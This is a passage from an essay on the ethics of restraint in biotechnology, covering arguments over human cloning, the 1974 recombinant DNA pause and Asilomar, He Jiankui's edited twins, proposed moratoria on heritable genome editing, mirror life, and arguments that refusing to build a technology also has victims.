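Kass did not think his case depended entirely on these arguments. He granted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. In crucial cases, though, he thought repugnance expresses "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His best example is incest between a father and an adult daughter who consents. Almost everyone is horrified by it, and a worry about inbreeding doesn't seem to explain the horror. Yet we don't conclude that the horror is a mistake just because we can't fully justify it. Kass put cloning in the same class and said that the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss the reaction.

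This argument has some force, because all moral reasoning starts from judgements that people cannot derive from anything more basic, and a theory that approved of cannibalism would be suspect for that reason alone. But prejudice feels the same to the person who holds it. In 1958 Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and many of the rest felt something like what Kass describes. By 2021 the figure was 94 per cent. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to arguments from disgust on the grounds that colonoscopies are disgusting but moral. The New Atlantis answers her fairly easily, since nobody finds a colonoscopy morally repugnant, but it concedes that racists have often felt moral repugnance.

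So the strength of a feeling cannot show which kind it is. One rough test is whether the feeling survives getting to know the people concerned. Disgust at mixed marriages mostly did not, and neither did the early alarm about IVF once the children were at school with everyone else's. Horror at incest has lasted much better. Nobody can yet run this test on cloning. In CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the executive director of Bush's Council said much the same: he expected the broad consensus against cloning children to meet its first test when the first clone was born. Until then, repugnance is a good reason to look for a wrong, and the case for a permanent ban has to rest on whatever wrong people find.

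### Harming someone by creating them

Robertson's more awkward objection applies to every argument made on the child's behalf. He wrote that "the harmful effects of cloning cannot truly harm the clone", because the only alternative for that child was not to exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Harming someone normally means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A cloned girl with a weak heart would otherwise not have existed, and if she is glad to be alive, it is hard to say that cloning made her worse off.

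Kass called this kind of reasoning a "philosophism" and said that parents plainly can harm a child in conceiving it, for example by passing on the AIDS virus. But his example does not fully answer the argument, because that same child might have been born without the virus, while the clone could not have existed without being cloned.

Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to develop the problem, thought that such choices could be wrong even if they harmed nobody. If a couple could have a healthy child by one method but choose another that will produce a sick one, they act wrongly, although the sick child has no complaint. This is a good reason not to use a dangerous technique when a safer one exists. But anyone who gives this reason has to give up the claim that cloning wrongs the clone, and it is no objection to cloning that is as safe as the alternatives.

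Another answer keeps the claim that cloning wrongs the person made. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who take money from a rich man to conceive a child who will be his slave. The slave may find his life worth living, and he would not exist without the contract. His parents have still wronged him, because they created him in order to violate his rights. The Council similarly said that people can suffer an injustice "quite apart from any experienced harm". So creating a person can wrong her. But slavery violates a right that nearly everyone recognises, whereas the two sides of the cloning debate dispute whether there is a right not to have a parent's genes, or not to have been chosen. The non-identity problem does not refute Kass, but it prevents him from relying on harm, so his case depends on his arguments about identity and despotism.

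### What better technique can and cannot remove

Safety objections to cloning weaken as the technique improves, but objections in principle do not. The two American bodies that advised presidents on cloning illustrate this difference, since both opposed it but for different reasons.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997), in *Recommendations of the Commission*, told President Clinton that trying to clone a child was morally unacceptable "at this time". All its members agreed that the danger to the child was too great, but they disagreed on whether safe cloning would be wrong and left that question open. They therefore recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Kass was scathing about this conditional restraint. He complained that once cloning became safe, the commission would have no agreed reason to object. He was right,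 but the commission was proposing to restrict a very private choice in a country whose religions disagree about cloning, and danger to children was the only reason everyone accepted.

Kass's Council went further in 2002. It worried that safety might become "a vanishing objection" if people went ahead with experiments, and it revived Ramsey's argument that there was no ethical way to find out whether cloning could be safe. It also added the objections about identity, manufacture and family. All 17 members who took a position wanted to ban cloning to produce children, although one or two said they might someday accept it in a rare case.

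At the time nobody had cloned a monkey from a body cell, and the Council expected to wait decades for evidence that cloned primates could live normal lives. Several teams have tried since. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group reported a failure in 2010, according to The New Atlantis. Qiang Sun and his colleagues in Shanghai reported the first success in 2018 and a cloned rhesus monkey in 2024.

| Reported | Animal | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Survived infancy |
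|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Rhesus monkey | 67 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | Long-tailed macaque, from foetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | Long-tailed macaque, from adult cells | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | Rhesus monkey | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

*The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, the opening of a book on the ethics of cloning, cites a 2020 study of healthy cloned macaques as a sign that the worry about abnormal development in primates has eased. It may have eased for the animals that survive. But if the 2018 results held in women, a doctor would need 21 volunteers to attempt pregnancy for two babies to be born, and no clones made from adult cells, which most customers would want to use, would survive. Sun's group did better in 2024, partly by giving the clone placenta-forming cells from an ordinary embryo. In people, that would use up a second embryo for each attempt, which many opponents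 would count as a further wrong.

If a laboratory transferred 79 embryos next year and got 79 healthy monkeys, the safety objection that the 1997 commission agreed on would nearly disappear. Kass's arguments would be as strong as before. Ramsey's argument would look odd, because it would still forbid in people a technique that worked perfectly in monkeys, on the grounds that the first person cloned could not volunteer.

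### The bans, and the clones that never came

After Dolly, 14 countries banned human cloning within a year, and more than thirty had followed within a few years, according to *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*. The United States never passed a federal ban. The President's Council on Bioethics explained that almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning children, but some members also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, others wanted to protect that research, and neither side would pass a law without getting its way. Seven of the Council's own members favored allowing research cloning, seven favored a ban and three favored a moratorium. An eighteenth member missed most of the meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*.

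The same disagreement prevented a treaty at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed one in 2001 that would have covered only the cloning of children, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also cover cloning for research. The General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The vote is weak evidence of states' views on cloning children, since Britain and other countries that voted against the declaration did so to protect research.

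The American position is still much the same in 2026. California and several other states forbid cloning a child, and the Food and Drug Administration says nobody may try it without its permission, but Congress has not made it a crime. No reliable report of a cloned human being exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes in extraterrestrial creators, announced one in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

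Laboratories have made cloned human embryos for stem-cell research since 2013, but thirty years after Dolly, nobody is known to have implanted one. Moral restraint may be part of the reason. Kass predicted that a ban would work partly because scientists who broke it could not publicly claim credit, which seems plausible. But a similar taboo did not stop a Chinese scientist from editing the genes of human embryos and bringing them to term in 2018. Editing was much easier. Anyone who wanted to clone a child would have to find dozens of surrogates and expect most of the pregnancies to fail, which would be hard to do in secret and would deter many people who have no moral objection.

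It is also unclear how many people want a clone. Kass (2001), in *The Ethics of Cloning*, told Congress that public demand was "extremely low", although he mentioned a Kentucky fertility specialist, Panos Zavos, who claimed to have received thousands of requests by email. Emails are weak evidence of demand because they take so little effort to send. Most of the medical problems that cloning might solve have other solutions, as The New Atlantis points out. Two carriers of the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, for instance, have a one-in-four chance of having an affected child, but they can use a donor or test their embryos. People do pay for cloning where it is legal and the risks fall on animals. The Texas company ViaGen clones dogs for about $50,000, and in November 2025 the former American football player Tom Brady announced that his dog was a clone of an earlier one.

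All three explanations are probably partly true, but the evidence does not show how much each contributes. Cloning is therefore a weaker example of successful restraint than it looks. It does count against Fletcher's necessity fallacy, the idea that whatever can be done will be done, though nobody has shown that people can clone a human being and bring it safely to birth. A country without clones, unlike one without the hydrogen bomb, also has nothing to fear from a rival that makes them.

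Demand for cloning may shrink further. In September 2025 Mitalipov's group in Oregon reported putting the nuclei of skin cells into eggs, as in cloning, but then making each egg discard about half its chromosomes so that sperm could fertilise it. They made 82 such eggs, and about 9 per cent of those they fertilised developed for six days, all with abnormal chromosomes. If the method ever becomes safe, a woman without eggs of her own could have a child genetically related to both her and her partner, and would have little reason to want a clone.

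## The view that we should wait: genetic engineering

The commission that advised President Clinton on cloning wanted a ban that would expire unless Congress renewed it. Biologists had done something similar in 1974, when they stopped some of their own experiments until they knew more about the dangers. Their pause became the standard example of conditional restraint, or "not yet".

Whether people say "not yet" or "never", nobody builds the technology today. But if asked what evidence would change their mind, someone who says "not yet" should be able to name some.

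The argument for waiting is that it keeps both choices open, whereas someone who releases a dangerous organism cannot call it back. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 200 units of harm. The expected value of building it now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11, so if the only options are to build it now or never, it is better never to build it. But if a few years of research would show whether the technology is safe, people can wait and build it only if it is. The expected value is then 0.9 × 10, or 9, minus any loss from the delay. This works only if researchers can settle the question without taking the same risk. If nobody learns anything during the delay, waiting amounts to never building the technology.

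### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found an easy way to grow foreign genes in bacteria, which meant many other laboratories could soon attempt experiments like Berg's.

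In July 1974, in an open letter in *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and giving them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, wanted the halt to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". They admitted that they had few data and that nobody had demonstrated the danger they feared. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied, and calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

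About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the research. They still could not say how dangerous it was, but *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out how it could go ahead. Scientists would build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to their best estimate of the risk. They would also defer a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

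The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory run carefully, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. The middle level, EK2, required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals or people to confirm this. A more secure laboratory could make up for less thoroughly tested bacteria. For example, scientists could insert random pieces of monkey DNA into EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory or into EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory.

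An NIH team then tested the feared accident directly in a P4 laboratory. The team gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Other researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH began to loosen the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest containment levels. Watson came to regret signing the letter because the danger turned out to be so small. But the signatories could not have known that in 1974, and the full pause lasted only about seven months.

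The historian Susan Wright doubts that the evidence alone explains the loosening. In her account, biologists lobbied hard against legislation, and the promise of a new industry made politicians receptive. This could be true even if the evidence was good. Her account still shows a weakness of conditional restraint, since the people who decide whether the conditions have been met may also want to go ahead.

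### Whom and what Asilomar left out

A few lawyers and a group of journalists attended Asilomar, but nobody represented the public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

Berg later defended the narrow agenda. He said the meeting lasted only a few days and the urgent question was whether the experiments might make people ill, while altering human genes was still speculative. He was probably right that a broader meeting would have agreed on less. His defence is weaker as a reason for leaving out weapons, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to engineer germs for war. Biologists in California could hardly have stopped that programme, but rules for preventing accidents don't address deliberate harm.

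Berg's defence does not answer Kennedy's complaint, and events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the complaint was fair. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of ordinary residents to study it. The panel mastered the subject over months of hearing evidence, and concluded that the work could go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required.

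### He Jiankui and the edited twins

The question Asilomar postponed became practical after 2012, when scientists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a tool for editing genes. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes small errors that disable the gene. If the cell is part of an embryo, the change may pass to all the child's descendants, which would make this heritable genome editing.

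In 2015, the organisers of an international summit called clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use, according to a BMJ blog post by one of them. The safety condition resembles the one in Berg's letter. The consensus condition is different, because no experiment can show that it has been met, and the organisers did not appoint anyone to judge whether it had been.

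In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana. *To Do or Not To Do* (Nichols, 2025) explains that he had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 so that the girls might resist HIV. The virus usually enters cells through the protein this gene makes. People who inherit two copies of a version of CCR5 that lacks 32 letters of DNA are highly resistant to the most common strains.

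The experiment failed to do what it set out to do, which was to give the girls the natural version of the gene that protects against HIV. In Nana, CRISPR changed both copies of the gene in ways that probably disable it, but nobody had tested whether those changes protect against HIV. In Lulu, it removed 15 DNA letters from one copy and left the other intact, so she probably has little or no protection. The data also showed signs of mosaicism, in which cells of the same embryo carry different edits. The girls also did not need the procedure. Their father had HIV and their mother did not, and clinics can already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm.

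A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. The case also revealed a third edited child. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he is now free and continues his gene-editing research without government support.

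David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and chaired the 2015 summit, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Chinese authorities said that He Jiankui had crossed an ethical line, but *Heritable consequences*, an essay from the National Association of Science Writers, says that nobody had explicitly drawn it. That is a little generous to him, because the "unless and until" wording was clear enough to rule out an unnecessary edit done in secret. But there was no penalty for ignoring it, and nobody had the job of enforcing it.

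### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. For a fixed period, perhaps five years, no country would allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, spent about two years discussing the plan internationally, assessed the case openly and found broad agreement among its own citizens. Countries would make these commitments voluntarily, without a treaty.

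Several leading scientists opposed the plan, although they did not want edited babies either. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, preferred strict regulation because she thought "moratorium" suggested an indefinite halt with no route to responsible use. Baltimore thought fixed rules were a poor fit for a fast-moving science. Doudna's worry does not really apply to the *Nature* proposal, which included both a time limit and a route to responsible use. Baltimore's applies to any fixed rule, but people who might defy their colleagues need to know what is forbidden, and flexible guidance had just failed to stop one of them.

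Other critics thought the scientists had skipped the question of whether it is acceptable to alter future generations at all. Baylis and Darnovsky argued that this question comes before "How can we proceed ethically?" The Center for Genetics and Society, which Darnovsky directed, said it was for all of humanity to answer. These critics suspected that people who set technical conditions have already decided to say yes once engineers meet them. That is sometimes true, but a government can require proof of safety without promising approval to whoever supplies it, because safety, like ability, can be necessary without being sufficient.

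Calls to wait continued as new threats appeared. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The key to ethical human germline editing is ‘slow science’* (2019) describes a plan that the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that year to follow He Jiankui, though he is not known to have produced a child. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) reports that on 27 May 2025 three bodies representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year global halt to germline editing. A statement from the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gives their reasons: nobody had shown the method to be safe, few patients needed it when other therapies were improving, and the world had reached no ethical consensus. Members of these bodies develop or sell some of those other therapies,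 and a scandal over edited babies could hurt them, which is a reason to check their arguments. The arguments seem sound on safety and more debatable on need.

It is easier to tell when a moratorium should end if it has a fixed date rather than a condition, because everyone can see when ten years have passed. But the date isn't tied to the dangers of editing. Ten years will be too short if the science goes badly, and families may wait for no good reason if it goes well. The 2019 plan handled this better because the end of its fixed period only allowed case-by-case review to begin.

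### Where embryo editing stands in late 2026

No country is known to expressly permit heritable genome editing. In 2020 a survey led by Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions. China extended its criminal law in 2021 to cover implanting edited embryos. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop the agency from considering any application to try heritable editing. Congress must renew that ban regularly, and some observers thought the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment might bring a change, according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2025).

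Undark (2026) names three American startups that had considered using embryo editing in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, that Origin wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Tie says the company will work only on severe, well-understood diseases. When an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose editing for enhancement, she paused and said the technology was not ready for that "right now" (*Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*, reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project). Her answer gives only a technical reason to wait, which is the kind of "not yet" that Baylis and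 Darnovsky had worried about.

The three therapy bodies answered such companies in November 2025. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that editing should proceed because "the technology is ready", partly because nobody has shown that it can work without adverse effects. The three bodies could have added that the claim is a plain case of the capacity fallacy, since the technology being ready would not settle whether to use it.

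The technique is improving. In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using a gentler method, base editing, on human embryos not meant for pregnancy. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, while base editing nicks one and swaps a single letter. Egli's laboratory had found in 2020 that cutting both strands often made embryos lose part or all of a chromosome. With base editing, the team found no large deletions and few small unwanted changes. But most of the edited embryos were mosaics, and embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. The team called clinical use premature.

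Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that Egli's team may have broken it. If so, the agreement was broader than the moratorium proposals, which mostly allowed laboratory research. For example, the Center for Genetics and Society's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, written by a scientist, supports at least a temporary halt to heritable editing but not a ban on experiments like Egli's. It seems better to restrict heritable editing than laboratory research, because without the research nobody can find out whether the safety condition has been met.

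Laboratory work can't settle every safety question, though. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer in Wisconsin, said the real safety question concerns "the birth and long-term follow-up of the child". Ramsey made the same objection to the first IVF experiments. Better tests on embryos and animals can reduce the risk to the first child, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

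Part of the worry is that an error would pass down a family permanently. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reports an argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that new ways of reversing edits undermine the long-standing prohibition. A reliable way to undo an edit would help later generations. It would do less for the first child, who might already have fallen ill, and doctors would also have to show that the reversal was safe.

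### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein and four colleagues at the research organisation RAND say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years.

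Some biologists used to want mirror bacteria. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror-image molecules, so drugs made from them could last longer. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how companies might have grown such drugs in vats of mirror bacteria. But the same property makes the bacteria frightening, because immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria largely through molecules that fit together by shape, and they might barely detect mirror ones. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also mostly be unable to infect or digest them.

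On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called in *Science* for a halt to any attempt to make mirror bacteria and published a supporting 299-page technical report, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some had worked towards mirror life themselves, and they knew of nobody still pursuing it. They concluded that a shortage of mirror-image food might not starve an escaped bacterium, because some nutrients have no handedness and a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on light and carbon dioxide would need little else. They could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They did not trust safety features, which mutations or malicious engineers might remove. The benefits looked small by comparison, because chemists can make many mirror molecules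 without a living mirror cell.

The group said that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This restraint is formally conditional, but in practice it may come close to prohibition. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, and the results might change the estimate of danger. But no such test could show how a living mirror bacterium would behave in an ocean or a forest, and the group is not willing to release one to find out.

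International bodies have mostly agreed. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund such work, according to ECOticias, an environmental news site. According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), the World Health Organization wants research on useful mirror molecules to continue, with clear red lines around organisms that can reproduce. None of these decisions is legally binding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and pledges from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for governments to act.

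The remaining dispute is over how early to stop on the path to a mirror organism. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria and that mirror genomes or sets of proteins could be key steps. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins, is an especially hard case because it could produce drugs in quantity but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Halting work on it would give up real medical benefits, while allowing that work would leave less time to react if somebody went on to attempt a mirror cell.

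### When waiting works

The recombinant DNA pause worked partly because scientists could test the risks they feared without doing much harm if they were wrong. Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria let them learn in small steps. Embryo editing can be tested this way only until the first pregnancy, and mirror life only until the first living cell. In those cases, people who want to wait have to agree beforehand on what indirect evidence would be enough to proceed, or else acknowledge that they oppose ever going ahead.

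Someone also has to judge the evidence and be able to refuse. The NIH could withhold grants, and in 1974 the few laboratories able to do the work depended heavily on them and on each other's good opinion. The NIH's guidelines did not bind private companies, but most said they would follow them. He Jiankui went ahead despite his colleagues' disapproval, and a company with private investors and a willing clinic abroad might do the same. Waiting on embryo editing therefore probably requires laws in many countries and a body that can decide when the conditions have been met. Ideally, that body would include people other than those who want to proceed.

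A halt is also easier to maintain if people lose little by waiting and related research can continue. Biologists in 1974 gave up a few kinds of experiment for less than a year. Holding off on mirror bacteria sacrifices even less at present, since no patient is waiting for one and chemists can still work on mirror molecules. But some couples do lose something under a halt to embryo editing. If both partners have sickle cell disease, all their embryos will normally inherit it, so testing embryos cannot help them have a healthy child who is genetically related to both. The longer the halt lasts, the more such couples there will be, and the more customers a clinic can expect if it breaks the halt.

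Of the two current cases, restraint is more likely to last for mirror life, because scientists raised concerns before anyone had a product to sell. But the pledges depend on funders withholding money. Foundations and governments can stop a project that needs decades of grants. They would have much less control over one that a startup could finish with roughly $30 million, the amount Preventive raised in 2025 for embryo editing.

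## The view that refusing to build also has victims

The people who suffer when a technology does not arrive are hard to identify. The parents of a gene-edited child who falls ill know what went wrong and whom to blame, but nobody can say exactly which patients a treatment would have saved if a halt had not delayed it by ten years. Some critics think the saying makes this imbalance worse. Its logic favours neither side, but people quote it almost entirely against building things, and there is no equally famous line about failing to build what we should.

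Lederberg made a similar complaint about bills to ban research on human foetuses. In his foreword to Fletcher's 1974 book, he wrote that such research might lead to healthier babies and fewer abortions, but that the losses from a ban were "too remote and too arcane to be widely understood".

### Relieving suffering and ending "genetic roulette"

Robert Francoeur, an embryologist and Catholic priest, defended a duty to build in a 1972 article, "We Can—We Must". He rejected the capacity fallacy, although his title sounds like it. He thought we must develop new technology because it can relieve suffering and because human beings are co-creators with God of an unfinished creation. Anyone can accept the appeal to suffering, but the appeal to co-creation will persuade only some believers, since Ramsey, also a Christian, concluded that there may be things people should never do.

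Francoeur also borrowed the British neurologist Lord Brain's point that nobody can foresee the consequences of stopping research either. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to halt research merely because its results are unpredictable, but it isn't a reason to continue, because two choices can both be uncertain without being equally dangerous. Nobody knows exactly what would happen if scientists made mirror bacteria or if they didn't, but only making them could start an infection that no immune system recognises.

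Fletcher (1971), in *Ethical Aspects of Genetic Controls*, made a similar case without appealing to God. He saw ordinary conception as "genetic roulette" and the basic choice as "Chance versus control", and thought that people who could prevent a disease had no good reason to leave it to luck. He considered laboratory reproduction more human than the usual kind because people choose and plan it. He also put needs before rights when the two conflicted, so he thought a supposed right to be born should give way to research that might prevent disease, even if the research destroyed embryos.

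Many of Fletcher's opponents feared that governments would use genetic control to create a docile population. He replied that tyranny comes first and then uses whatever tools it has. He quoted Lederberg, who said he would let someone put electrodes in his brain only at gunpoint, and that "the gun is the problem". Fletcher was right about where tyranny starts, but a tool can still make a tyranny harder to overthrow. Putting needs first also means limiting some rights, which Fletcher accepted. He thought the right to have children did not extend to knowingly having a disabled child, but he did not say who would enforce that limit.

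### A duty to have healthier children

Julian Savulescu, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that parents have a duty to prefer choice over chance. His 2001 principle of procreative beneficence says that people should have the child they expect to have the best life. Under this principle, a couple with five IVF embryos should choose the one that tests show has a much lower risk of serious disease. A systematic review, *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, reports that some writers now use the principle to argue that parents should edit out disability, and that many disabled people and disability scholars have sharply criticised such views.

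In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that Savulescu had confused reasons with obligations. Parents have some reason to want the best for their children, but even excellent parents don't do everything they think would be best. He added that Savulescu's principle would make parents complicit in prejudice. For example, a child with lighter skin might expect an easier life in a racist society, and it seems wrong to tell parents to select for that.

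Procreative beneficence is also an awkward basis for claiming that refusal has victims. If the couple picks an embryo at random and the child falls ill, that child would not have existed had they chosen differently. This is the non-identity problem again, and here it counts against those who want to use the technology. Editing is different because a doctor who corrects a gene in an embryo may spare the same child who would otherwise have had the disease.

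Savulescu, Pugh and colleagues (2015) argued in *The moral imperative to continue gene editing research on human embryos* that anyone who intentionally refrains from life-saving research is "morally responsible for the foreseeable, avoidable deaths" that follow. They said that about 6 per cent of babies have a serious birth defect that is at least partly genetic, and that precise editing could virtually eradicate such defects, helping nearly 8 million children a year. Embryo selection could not do this, because avoiding a disease that depends on many genes might require choosing from hundreds of thousands of embryos.

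The figure of 8 million is best treated as a distant upper limit. Almost every couple at risk would have to conceive in a laboratory, with a method that nobody has yet shown to be safe. Savulescu and colleagues thought it would be "highly unethical" to bring an edited embryo to term before the method was shown to be safe, and the research they defended used embryos that could never have become babies. Their 2015 position was therefore compatible with a moratorium on pregnancies from edited embryos, but not with the broader halt to research that some scientists wanted. Gyngell, Bowman-Smart and Savulescu (2019) went further in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*, arguing that many uses of heritable editing will be moral imperatives.

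In *Getting better all the time*, the British philosopher John Harris extended the duty to cure disease to include enhancement, arguing that using genetic technology to make people healthier, more intelligent and longer-lived is "our moral duty". A reviewer of his book for the Progress Educational Trust objects that such a duty has no obvious stopping point. A child's life might go slightly better if she could navigate by echoes, as bats do, so parents would apparently have to engineer echolocating children. Harris could answer that small benefits create only weak reasons, but then he would need to say how large a benefit must be to create a duty.

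*A not so new eugenics* raises a different problem. Harris and Savulescu both leave enhancement to individual choice, although their theory seems to call for the state to encourage or even require it. This is not strictly inconsistent, since governments leave many duties unenforced, such as keeping promises to friends. But they do enforce some duties parents owe their children, including schooling and basic medical care. If enhancement mattered as much as those, it would be strange to make it optional.

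### Pinker's demand

In *The moral imperative for bioethics*, published in the *Boston Globe* in August 2015, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the main moral goal of bioethics should be to "Get out of the way". Scientists were then debating whether to halt embryo editing. Pinker cited an estimate that the world had lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to disease and disability in 2010, about a third of the total possible, and said medicine was reducing that loss. He did not want vague principles like "dignity", or fears about the distant future, to delay research with likely benefits.

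Pinker argued that simply pausing to think is not prudent, for two reasons. First, delaying an effective treatment by even a year could mean death or disability for millions of people. Second, nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so policies based on longer-range predictions will probably do more harm than good. People once condemned vaccination, anaesthesia and IVF, all of which proved enormously beneficial.

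These reasons conflict, because the harm done by a year's delay depends on whether the treatment works, which is also a prediction. Pinker himself mentioned the painkiller Vioxx as one of the products that disappointed people. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after millions had taken it, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. He thought doctors could deal with foreseeable harms as they arose, but Vioxx had already harmed some patients by the time it was withdrawn. His list of successes also includes only treatments that survived the criticism.

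Pinker's demand was narrower than it sounded, because he accepted existing safeguards for patients' safety and consent. Nature News' *Bioethics accused of doing more harm than good* (2015) reported that many people disagreed with him. In *The Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, one critic, Daniel Sokol, who had sat on ethics committees, found the suggestion surprising but thought many scientists would share it. In *Pinker on the moral imperative for bioethics* (2015), the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch thought Pinker had overstated his case but liked the idea of a new default, in which society welcomes scientific advances unless there is "strong reason to worry". This default reverses the presumptive reading of the saying by putting the burden of proof on objectors.

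### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offered a more careful argument for moving the burden of proof. They suspected that many objections to enhancing human beings come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. One of their examples was a study in which researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Some of the customers already had much more reliable service than others. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep it.

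The test is meant to expose this bias. The length of human life makes a good example, because the President's Council on Bioethics had discussed it:

1. Someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad overall. The Council had many misgivings about using medicine to make people live much longer.
2. Ask the same person whether decreasing it would be good. The Council said that it would not want shorter lives either.
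3. If both changes would be bad, the present value must be better than the values on either side of it, which mathematicians call a local optimum. Most values of most quantities are not local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours were.
4. The person therefore owes an explanation of why the present value is so good. If none is forthcoming, status quo bias is a reasonable suspicion.

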